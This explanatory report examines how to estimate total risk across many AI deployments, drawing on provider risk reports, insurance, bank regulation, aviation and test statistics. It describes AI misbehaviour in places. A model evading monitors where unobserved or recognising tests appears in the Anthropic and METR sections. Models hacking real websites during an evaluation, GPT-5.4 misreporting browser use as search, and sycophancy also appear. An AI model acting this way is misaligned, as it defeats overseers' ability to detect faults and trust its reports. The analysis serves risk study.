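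Anthropic's report covers customers' deployments mainly by claiming that catastrophic harm from external use is unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company. Anthropic reasons that external use is probably smaller in volume and more conservative. The report spends about a page on this claim and about eight on safeguards for internal use. An earlier Anthropic risk assessment helps to explain this emphasis, since it identified the threat as arising in powerful organisations that use models heavily, for example to write large amounts of critical code. Focusing on such organisations is a sensible way to look for catastrophic risk, but it leaves the report with little evidence about thousands of ordinary deployments.

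Anthropic argues that a model used internally would probably have to make several harmful attempts, that some would happen where monitors are watching, and that staff would detect at least one and respond. If each attempt had a 10% chance of detection, the chance of detecting at least one of 20 independent attempts would be 88%. But if the model could tell where nobody was watching, the attempts would not be independent, and all of them might go undetected. Much of Anthropic's case depends on the claim that its models lack strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately without leaving signs. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of its other claims fail too.

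In February, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "very low". It later raised the rating to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz leaned towards "medium", and pointed to an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic noticed this only when it reviewed old records after the incidents at OpenAI.

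The same report disclosed another lapse, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes as more serious than the change of rating. For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not cover 133 million contractor chats. Such lapses are a reason not to take a provider's risk estimate on trust, but also a reason to require one, because Anthropic disclosed this lapse while reporting on its risks.

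### METR's review

Anthropic gave its internal version of the report to METR, a research group that evaluates advanced AI models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

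The choice of grounds matters a great deal for total risk. If a model lacks an ability, it lacks it in every deployment, just as it lacks dangerous knowledge that the developer filtered out of its training data. Evidence of incapacity therefore covers all uses at once. But that evidence goes out of date when a more capable model arrives, and Anthropic released Opus 5 soon after the report's cut-off date. Evidence that safeguards work could carry over to later models, at least in part, but METR found that evidence inadequate.

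Another difficulty is that models may recognise when someone is testing them. METR (2026) raised this as its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in a review published in March. Bengio and colleagues also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A provider that estimates total risk by generalising from a few thousand tests to billions of uses assumes that the model behaves similarly in both.

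METR's October review was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. METR had much more access, including to extensive unpublished data from Anthropic, for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). That review again supports the judgement that catastrophic risk was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress from automated research.

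A provider can estimate its own risk, negotiate the terms on which outsiders check the estimate, and rewrite its thresholds. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Anthropic has already dropped commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance of safety. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the change, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility.

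A company that can revise its commitments at will answers for total risk only by publishing its own estimate of it, though Amodei may be right that rigid commitments become outdated in this field. Stronger responsibility would require someone outside the company who can reject the estimate or make the company pay when the estimate proves wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan propose both liability and standards for how AI companies govern themselves.

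Even an honest estimate under strict outside review would cover only one provider's models. A fraudster can use models from three companies, and none of them would see the whole fraud.

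## The case for supervising all deployments together: insurers, banks and aviation

A shop sees only its own agent, and a provider sees only its own models and often doesn't know what its customers do with them. Under the third position, total risk should therefore be judged by a body that looks across many deployers and, ideally, across providers too. Institutions in three industries already do similar work. Insurers ask how many of their customers one event could hit, bank regulators inspect suppliers that many banks share, and aviation authorities add up the effect of a fault over every aircraft that has it.

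### One cause, ten thousand claims

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 online shops against mistakes by their AI agents, and each shop has a 1% chance per year of a $50,000 claim. If the mistakes are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, and the number will almost always fall between 70 and 130. A premium of $700 per shop brings in $7 million, enough to pay even 130 claims.

Now suppose all the shops use the same model, and the only cause of claims is a faulty update to it, which has a 1% chance of happening in any year. In most years no shop makes a claim, but in a year with a faulty update all 10,000 do, and the insurer owes $500 million.

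Each shop's expected loss is $500 a year in both cases, so the insurer couldn't distinguish them even if every shop estimated its own risk perfectly.

Insurers call this danger *accumulation risk*, meaning that one cause triggers claims under many policies at once. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, list six conditions that make a risk insurable, including that losses are independent. They compared 55 threats from AI with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that dependence on a few models is the clearest new problem for insurers. They also cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the *Financial Times* that insurers might absorb a very large AI loss at one customer, but can't readily price a mistake by an AI provider that hits many customers and creates "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

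### Where accumulation comes from

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of accumulation risk, tracing it to single points of failure, shared triggers and interactions between agents.

A model provider can be a single point of failure, as can a cloud company or a maker of popular business software. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of the market for business access to models, according to Trout and colleagues. In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, found that it had become sycophantic, and reversed the change a week later.

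A shared trigger can affect many deployments at once, even if they have no supplier in common. After Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. If a senior court extended this liability, every company with a chatbot would immediately become more expensive to insure, whichever model it used. No test of any model could reveal this risk. Some attacks also work on many models, such as hidden instructions that spread from one agent to the next. So far, these attacks have only been demonstrated by researchers and have not caused a major loss.

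AI agents can cause harm by interacting, even when each would behave acceptably alone. In early 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing Chat into playing an "evil" character and posted the results online. Bing Chat then found the posts when it searched the web, which made the character easier to bring out again. Trout and colleagues worry about faster feedback loops of this kind between agents that trade or buy for different companies. They estimate that no more than fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time.

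They also give three reasons to be less worried. Providers run several families of models that fail in different ways, most application developers keep a second provider ready, and companies rebuild their AI software so often that hidden faults have less time to build up. The second provider helps most in an outage, because software can detect that a model has stopped responding and switch. It helps much less when the first model keeps giving plausible but wrong answers.

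Some of these writers have a commercial interest. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, and the other contributors include staff from Aon, Anthropic, OpenAI and the insurers QBE and Generali. They mainly recommend that the industry build what it needs to sell much more AI cover. Insurers are asking the right question about total risk, but they don't yet have the data to answer it. The writers admit, though it doesn't help their case, that nobody systematically tracks what share of deployed agents relies on the same three providers. They also report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in older policies that don't mention AI.

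### The exclusions of 2026

Many insurers have responded by trying to avoid the risk. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages their property. One of the forms excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, defined to include any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). If a shop has this clause in its policy and its AI assistant gives a customer the wrong weight limit for a ladder that then breaks, the shop may have to pay the claim itself.

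W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance also filed AI exclusions, and Trout and colleagues report that American regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that the industry was preparing for more exclusions. A month later, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 generative-AI exclusion records in force.

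Not all insurers are retreating from AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a divided market in which most insurers were still silent on AI. QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their cyber policies apply to AI instead of excluding it, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026). John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, opposes broad exclusions because they could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). A few specialists sell policies written for AI, with limits of up to $50 million.

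The exclusions are weaker evidence of correlated failure than they may seem, because an insurer might exclude AI only because it has too few past claims to set a price. Lyons illustrates the insurers' worry with a badly calibrated camera on a production line that passes thousands of defective products, causing thousands of identical claims. All of those claims come from a single deployment, and the factory's own risk assessment could have covered them.

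Trout and colleagues favour a narrower exclusion for now, limited to losses that start with a failure of the provider's model. That exclusion would be hard to apply. If a shop's agent invents a refund policy, the cause could be the model's tendency to invent things or the shop's failure to give it the real policy. Without good records of what the agent received and did, the shop and its insurer would have to argue about the cause after the loss.

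### Why a second supplier may not help

The insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warned in November 2026 that buying models from two providers may not make a company's risks independent. Cueto's account of their report distinguishes *concentration*, where many organisations rely on the same provider or infrastructure, from *correlation*, where separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, design or decision methods. For example, two banks whose models have no common supplier might turn down the same kinds of creditworthy applicants, even if neither model has an outage.

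This is expert judgement, drawn from interviews with 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), the study didn't measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. Finding out how often different models make the same mistakes would take experiments. The interviews do show that a large insurer takes the possibility of such failures seriously enough to advise customers to map their dependencies beyond their direct suppliers.

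### What an insurer could oversee

Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool incident reports, record which models their customers depend on, and estimate the losses from a set of disasters, including losses so large that they are expected only once in 100 or 250 years. Insurers already do this for hurricanes and, increasingly, for cyberattacks. They have also made new technology safer. American insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because electrical equipment was causing fires, and they came to use its mark of approval to decide whether to insure a product.

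An insurer has money at stake, so it has a stronger reason than most auditors to estimate risk accurately. But it only needs to estimate the losses it has agreed to pay. Much of a model's total risk is outside any policy, including the harm to a person who follows bad medical advice from a free chat product, to the victim of a fraudster's email, and to everyone who can no longer trust a photograph. Trout and colleagues concede that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse. They also cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits.

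An insurer that discovers a dangerous accumulation of risk can protect itself by refusing to cover it. This leaves the total risk unchanged, and the deployers bear it without insurance. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could absorb catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars and that governments would have to back the cover for anything much larger, as the United States did for terrorism after insurers withdrew cover following the 11 September 2001 attacks.

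### Why bank regulators went to the suppliers

Bank regulators cannot withdraw from a risk in this way. They had long required each bank to manage its suppliers, for example by checking a cloud company's security and planning how to leave if the service failed. Every bank can pass these checks while the banking system remains exposed. Suppose 50 banks use the same cloud company, and each has a sound plan to move to the same rival within a week. An examiner would approve any one of these plans, but the rival may not have room for 50 banks at once, and an examiner would notice this only by reading the plans together.

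A single bank also has little power over a large supplier, and it would be wasteful for 50 banks to inspect the same data centre. So the European Union and the United Kingdom added direct oversight of the most important suppliers, while banks kept their existing duties.

The EU did this in its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. Each financial firm keeps a register of its contracts for computing services and gives it to the authorities. The three EU-level authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets combine the registers. They consider which institutions rely on each supplier, what would happen if the supplier failed, and how easily its customers could replace it. They then designate the critical suppliers and assign one of the three authorities to oversee each.

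The overseer can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. A supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection faces daily fines of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover. The supplier may reject a recommendation if it explains why, but national regulators can make financial firms stop using the service as a last resort.

In Britain, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a *critical third party* if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the financial regulators can then make rules directly for that supplier, including rules on testing and incident reporting.

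The EU authorities published their first list in November 2025, naming 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the list. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the British Treasury had yet to designate any company a year after the rules there took effect, and urged it to designate critical AI and cloud providers. The committee also wanted financial authorities to test how the financial system would cope with a shock from AI, and Trout and colleagues repeat that call.

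### Would the same method work for AI models?

Records that deployers already keep could serve a similar purpose to the EU registers. The online shop's profile for its refund agent includes the model version. If every company filed such a profile, a regulator could count how many refund agents, loan assessors and medical assistants run on the same version, and would know whom to warn about a fault. The count is harder when companies use a model through a cloud provider. The shop's contract may be with Amazon when the model is Anthropic's, so the filing would have to name both the model and the seller.

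But both regimes apply only to services for the financial sector. Nobody collects a comparable register from shops, schools or hospitals, and private users of a chat product file nothing. Extending the registers to every business would heavily burden small companies, and regulators might learn little from millions of entries about routine uses such as summarizing meetings.

The regimes also deal mainly with interruptions and security. It is easy to tell when an outage starts and ends, but a model that stays online and misjudges a certain kind of borrower may not be recorded as an incident anywhere. Bank supervisors do examine the models that individual banks use to assess credit. To catch a fault common to many banks, though, an overseer would have to compare credit decisions across banks.

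*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) addresses this gap between one bank's model and the whole system. Nagaraj and Lee are economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, but they write in their own names and call the work preliminary. They use "systemic risk" in its usual financial sense, the danger that trouble spreads until it threatens the financial system. The EU AI Act uses the term in a different sense.

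Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance that the borrower defaults, the share of the debt the bank would then lose, and the amount owed. For an AI agent, Nagaraj and Lee substitute the chance of a harmful action, its severity, and its "blast radius", roughly how much the action can reach. The result is a form of per-deployment risk. They then consider a large group of agents built on one model and look at the average loss in the worst cases.

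If the agents' faults are separate, this worst-case loss per agent shrinks as the group grows, because most agents have an ordinary year when some have a bad one. If the agents share a model that can fail for all of them, the loss per agent never falls below a certain level, however many agents join. For example, when one faulty update causes every claim from the insured shops, the worst year in a hundred costs the insurer $50,000 per shop, whether it covers 100 shops or 10,000.

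Nagaraj and Lee add a reason why careful companies won't solve the problem themselves. When trouble can spread from one company's agents to another's, other companies get part of the benefit of preventing it, so each company spends too little on prevention. The shortfall grows with the harm that could spread. This is a standard argument for regulation, and it applies even if every deployer looks after its own interests perfectly.

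They conclude that monitoring can't remove the floor and that regulators would have to limit dependence on any single model in advance. This goes further than their evidence. Their numbers are illustrative, and they call fitting the theory to real data the central open problem. They show what a shared failure would do to a group of agents, but not how likely one is. Their result for irreversible harm also assumes that no review can stop the action in time, which may be false where a person has to approve a payment before any money moves. And a limit on dependence would itself do harm if it pushed a hospital from the most accurate model to a worse one.

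### How aviation divided its accident target

Aviation has gone furthest in connecting individual limits to a total. Its limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours was derived from an overall target.

Earlier airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. To turn this target for the whole aircraft into one that the designer of a single system could use, they assumed that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic. Dividing the target equally among them gives each a limit of one in a billion per flight hour.

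European guidance calls the figure of 100 arbitrary, but the total accident rate depends on it. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions and each only just met its limit, system failures would cause ten times as many accidents as the target allows. We can therefore infer something about the whole aircraft's risk from the limit for each condition only because someone first chose a total and then estimated how many conditions would share it.

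An AI regulator could copy the procedure, at least for a narrow kind of harm. It might cap the number of people that medical assistants built on one model may seriously mislead each year, then give each assistant a share of the cap based on its number of users. But an aircraft's failure conditions are largely settled once the design is finished, while new deployments of a model appear daily. If the number of assistants doubled, the regulator would have to halve everyone's share, refuse newcomers or accept a higher total. The shares also wouldn't restrain fraudsters, who would ignore them. The aviation target likewise excludes deliberate attacks, which airports and airlines handle under separate security rules.

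Harm from AI also has no unit as convenient as the flight hour. Counting requests would not work as well, because a thousand requests for jokes carry less risk than a thousand for drug doses.

### The 737 MAX estimate

When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds a fault in aircraft already in service, it estimates how many accidents the fault will cause across the whole fleet. Roughly, it multiplies the number of aircraft by the hours each will fly, how often the fault will occur per hour, and the chance that it will cause a crash. The result doesn't depend on which airline owns each aircraft. The method also estimates the risk to an individual passenger, which can look acceptable even when the total risk for the fleet does not.

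In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX of the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had led the aircraft's software to push the nose down repeatedly. In December, the FAA estimated that the fault, if uncorrected, would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of a fleet of some 4,800 aircraft. The estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly.

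For an airline with ten of these aircraft, the estimate implies about a 3% chance of one crash over the working lives of all ten. The airline's own safety record would almost certainly contain no evidence against the design, so it might never have a reason to suspect a problem. This is as strong a case as any for having someone estimate the risk across the whole fleet.

The FAA had already ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond and, despite the estimate, it let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the type three days later. A committee of the US House of Representatives released the estimate that December. An overseer can have the right total and still decide badly, particularly if the total depends on an optimistic assumption about how people will react.

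For a fault in a widely used AI model, it makes sense to do the same calculation, multiplying the number of deployments by how much each is used, how often the fault appears, and how often it does harm. The last factor is much harder to estimate than in aviation, because a deadline the model invents may do one person no harm but cause another to lose their benefits. A regulator would need a separate estimate of this factor for each major kind of use, which relates to Khlaaf's point about context.

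The FAA also starts with information that no AI regulator has. Every airliner is registered, and airlines must log its hours and report certain faults. When a model runs on its provider's servers, the provider counts the requests and could be required to report them. Such a model is also easier to withdraw than an aircraft, since OpenAI took only a week to withdraw its sycophantic update everywhere. Once a model's weights are published, the provider can no longer count every request or withdraw every copy.

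## What a set of separate limits proves about the total

Suppose every deployer of a model could show that its own use will do no more than a certain amount of harm on average. Anyone who had all of these limits could add them up to get a ceiling on the model's total risk, without knowing why any deployment fails. The calculation is sound, but it depends on conditions that real deployments often don't meet.

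### Why the limits add up

Let bᵢ be a ceiling on the expected harm from deployment i over a year. The expected harm from n deployments over that year is then at most b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ. If 1,000 shops each show that their refund agent's expected harm is at most $500 a year, the expected harm from the 1,000 agents together is at most $500,000 a year.

This is true even if the failures are related. Suppose two shops each have a 10% chance of losing $1,000 in a year, so each expects to lose $100. If the failures are unrelated, there is a 1% chance that both lose and an 18% chance that exactly one does, so the expected total is $20 + $180 = $200. If a single fault causes both losses, there is a 10% chance of losing $2,000, and the expected total is again $200. For the same reason, the insurer with 10,000 shops could expect to pay $5 million a year whether or not the claims had a common cause.

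Total risk, defined as expected harm, does not rise merely because failures happen together, which is a point in favour of assessing deployments one at a time.

However, a correct ceiling can still be of little use. A cap of $2,000 a day on unapproved refunds permits $730,000 a year per shop, or $730 million across 1,000 shops, even if their actual losses are a thousandth of that. The sum also grows with each new deployment, so calculating it requires knowing how many there are. Aviation regulators could divide a target for the whole aircraft among its failure conditions only because they first assumed how many conditions there were.

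### What the sum can leave out

The sum of the limits is a ceiling on a model's total risk only if it includes every use of the model. Suppose the 1,000 shops make 90% of the requests, and the rest come from a chat product and a few fraudsters. The shops' limits don't cover the other 10%. If one fraudster stole $2 million with the model's help, that loss alone would be four times the shops' combined limit.

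Coverage can also lapse when the provider retires a version of the model. Test results apply only to the version tested, so every ceiling based on them loses its support on the same day, even if the shops have changed nothing. Ceilings based on ordinary software, such as the payment cap, still hold.

Each ceiling also has to count harm to outsiders. Suppose a software company lets an agent maintain a small piece of code used in hundreds of other companies' products. The company restricts which files the agent can change and estimates that its own expected loss is at most $10,000 a year. If the agent introduces a security flaw, attackers may break into many of those other companies, while the company that maintains the code loses little except some reputation. Its $10,000 ceiling may be correct for its own losses, but it leaves out the harm to the other companies. Counting the same harm twice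 is a much smaller problem. If the company and its users all include the break-ins, the sum is higher than necessary but still a valid ceiling.

The last condition is that no harm arises only from a combination of outputs. An attacker who splits a task might get a list of a company's staff from one assistant, a polite payment reminder from another and the code for a login page from a third. Each deployer could truthfully report that its own assistant did nothing harmful.

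Harm can also grow faster than the number of failures. Suppose ten hospitals in a city use the same model to manage admissions, and each has a 1% chance per year of a serious failure. When one hospital's system fails, the others take most of its patients, and only 20 people get delayed care. Ten assessments based on this figure add up to an expected 2 delayed patients a year. But if all ten systems fail together, none of the hospitals can take the others' patients, and 2,000 people get delayed care. If every failure has a cause that affects all ten systems, the expected number is 1% of 2,000, or 20 a year, ten times the total from the separate assessments. A hospital could allow for this in its own assessment, but only if it knew which model its neighbours used.

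Copies of a model might also influence one another. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* discusses misalignment that spreads while a model is in use. This spread could become easier if agents keep memories or share context. The paper notes that Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos was the only company risk report that had explicitly discussed this risk for particular deployments.

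### A thousand clean test records

A payment system can enforce a cap, but deployers have to test for good judgement because nothing can enforce it. Suppose each of 1,000 deployers gives its agent 3,000 test tasks and sees no failures.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, each deployer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000, though the rate may not be zero. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. In general, n tests without a failure bound the rate at about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies this rule to a limit of one failure in a billion and finds that showing it by testing alone would take about three billion runs without a failure.

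If each deployer's agent handles 10,000 tasks a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 permits 10 failures a day per deployer and 10,000 across all 1,000 deployers. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) gives a smaller example. If an agent may fail in 0.5% of its actions and takes 1,000 of them without supervision, we should expect about 5 failures, and the chance of none is only 0.7%.

If someone collects all the test results, the total is 3 million tests without a failure, which bounds the average failure rate at about 1 in a million.

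| | Separate records | Pooled record |
|---|---|---|
| Clean tests behind each bound | 3,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Highest failure rate not ruled out | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Failures permitted per day in 10 million tasks | 10,000 | 10 |

Both limits come from the same tests, but the one based on separate records is 1,000 times higher because those records rule out far fewer unseen failures. Neither limit is an estimate of how many failures will happen, and the true number might be zero.

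The lower figure requires the tests to be independent. If all 1,000 deployers had downloaded the same 3,000 test tasks, pooling their results would add almost no information, and the bound would be about 1 in 1,000 again. The higher figure holds even if the tests overlap, because if the average failure rate were above 1 in 1,000, at least one deployer's rate would be too, and that deployer would have had at most about a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

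Both figures require tests that represent actual traffic. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies certificates for AI agents, warns that the certificates hold only under assumptions that the audits don't test. A shop that tests its agent on last year's refund requests may learn little about how it will handle a new product that customers return for new reasons. Human review can also distort the evidence. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that if a reviewer was rejecting the agent's bad actions, a run without failures is evidence about the reviewer. The operator needs to know how often the agent will fail when nobody is checking.

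Testers may also miss a kind of failure because none of their tests has triggered it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes to keep updating an upper limit on the chance that the next input will reveal a new kind of failure, and to stop testing only when this limit is low enough. The limit has to come from the test results because, without assumptions about the inputs, the only limit a tester could safely fix in advance is 100%.

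A good average can hide one very bad deployment. If one deployer's agent fails once in 1,000 tasks and the other 999 deployers' agents never fail, the average failure rate is 1 in a million, but all 10 daily failures fall on that one deployer's customers. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) found a similar problem with single safety thresholds for AI agents' tool calls. Some thresholds set for a 1% violation rate let violations reach 21.2%. The paper concludes that protecting a rare, high-risk category requires certifying that category directly. A regulator with the pooled figure would still need Khlaaf's separate assessments to decide whether the model was safe enough for a particular clinic.

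Real deployers may also run far fewer than 3,000 tests. *READY or Not* (2026), a method for deciding when a company's agent is ready to work unattended, uses 375 held-out cases in one demonstration. Even if the agent passed all 375, that would show only that its failure rate is at most 0.8%, which allows up to 80 failures a day at 10,000 tasks a day.

### Why nobody holds the pooled figure

By default, nobody receives all the deployers' test results. The results may contain customers' data or reveal a weakness to competitors and to people who might sue. A deployer also has little reason to pay to make its records comparable with those of companies it doesn't know. One deployer might count a wrongful refund as a failure, while another counts a missing contract clause. Pooling these records properly would require the model version, a shared definition of failure, and enough of the test inputs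 to remove duplicates.

A provider can measure failures in its own product more easily. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last answer, and has a new model write another. Automated graders then count how often the new answers contain each of 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. After release, the same graders check real conversations, so OpenAI can compare the rates it forecast with the rates in actual use.

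OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5 across several models. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which OpenAI may be able to fix. For GPT-5.4, assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous version gave a better forecast than the simulation in 9 of the 20 categories.

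The study used about 1.3 million conversations, but it excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the programming interface and the coding tool Codex from these forecasts. Most companies that build products on OpenAI's models are therefore missing from the figures. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure just below that level could still happen almost 50 times a day among the 1,000 deployers' 10 million tasks.

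### The same average, a different worst year

As with the insured shops, a common cause does not change the average but makes the worst year far worse. If each of the 1,000 deployments has a 1% chance per year of a serious breakdown, the expected number is 10 a year whether or not the breakdowns share a cause. But if they all share one cause, there is a 1% chance each year that all 1,000 fail at once.

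Even a small shared risk greatly raises the chance that every deployment fails together. If a tenth of each deployment's risk comes from one common cause, an ordinary year has about 9 breakdowns, but there is a 0.1% chance per year that all 1,000 fail. If the deployments were fully independent, that chance would be negligible.

Dependence also changes how much we can learn from experience. Suppose all 1,000 deployments run for ten years without a breakdown. If their failures are independent, this amounts to 10,000 clean deployment-years, which bounds the risk at about 0.03% per year. If only a common cause could make them fail, it amounts to ten clean years, and a yearly risk as high as 26% remains possible. A regulator who doesn't know how dependent the failures are can't tell which bound applies.

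### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, propose a way to learn more from tests in which nothing goes wrong. A language model's answers are partly random, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next. They define a question's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one answer to it will show a given unwanted behaviour. Two questions may both get safe answers in a test even if one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a billion.

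If p₁, p₂ and so on are the elicitation probabilities of the questions that users will ask, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ),

where ∏ means that we multiply the terms for all the questions. Each term is the chance that one answer is fine, so the product is the chance that they all are. Jones and colleagues call the result the *aggregate risk*. The multiplication works even though every answer comes from the same weights. A flaw in the weights raises many of the probabilities, but once we know them, each answer is a separate random draw.

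Aggregate risk is different from expected harm. If a model answers a million questions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%, and the expected number is 1. With 10 million questions, the chance is 99.995% and the expected number is 10. With 10 billion, the chance is barely higher, but the expected number is 10,000. The formula therefore suits disasters that must not happen even once. For wrongful refunds, we would add the probabilities and multiply by the cost of a refund.

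Much of the danger often comes from a few unusual questions that a small test will not include. Jones and colleagues use the worst questions they have already seen to estimate how bad the worst one will be. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises, then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such a score is. If the points lie close to a straight line, the researchers extend that line to rarer questions.

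Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a probability of 1 in 100 million and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved from eight to four. If the line through these two points continues, that number halves again with every tenfold increase in questions, so the worst of 10,000 would have a probability of 1 in 100 and the worst of 100,000 a probability of 1 in 10. A developer who tested 1,000 questions once each would probably have seen nothing wrong.

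For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, then measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were, and the average error was about a factor of 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Their method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

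Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of many deployers. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions, each making Claude an assistant in a field such as sales or medicine. They then gave the assistants multiple-choice questions in which one option was a bad choice, such as seeking power or avoiding being shut down. Using results from at most 1,000 assistants, they forecast the highest probability of a bad choice among tens of thousands, with an average error of 5 percentage points. When every tested assistant had at most a 50% chance of making the bad choice, the average error was 14 points. The questions were artificial, and an agent with real tools may behave differently, but the experiment shows how a provider could test some deployments to estimate the danger in others.

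The method assumes that future questions will resemble the test questions. This is doubtful for attackers, who change their approach when it fails, and for customers who find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues also made no forecasts beyond 1,000 times the size of the test. The 1,000 deployers handle 3.65 billion tasks a year, over a million times as many as any one of them tested. Pooling their 3 million tests would reduce the ratio to about 1,200, close to the range of those forecasts.

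### Later tests of the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on questions marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where the forecast was worst, the true value was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

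This test was demanding because each forecast used only 44 questions, less than half the smallest set in the original study. In another check on WildChat, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast a similar score for deployments ten times the size of the test. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test questions but too high with 5,000 or 25,000, so more data did not reliably remove the error.

Underestimates can happen when the test lacks a rare kind of question. In one of their artificial experiments, specially designed attacks made up 0.32% of the inputs. A test of 44 inputs had an 87% chance of containing no attacks, while a deployment of 891 inputs had a 94% chance of containing at least one. Extrapolating from the scores of ordinary inputs can't show how the model will respond to a kind of attack missing from the test. Similarly, a deployer whose customers never ask the question that causes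 trouble elsewhere can't predict the model's response to it by extrapolating from the questions they do ask.

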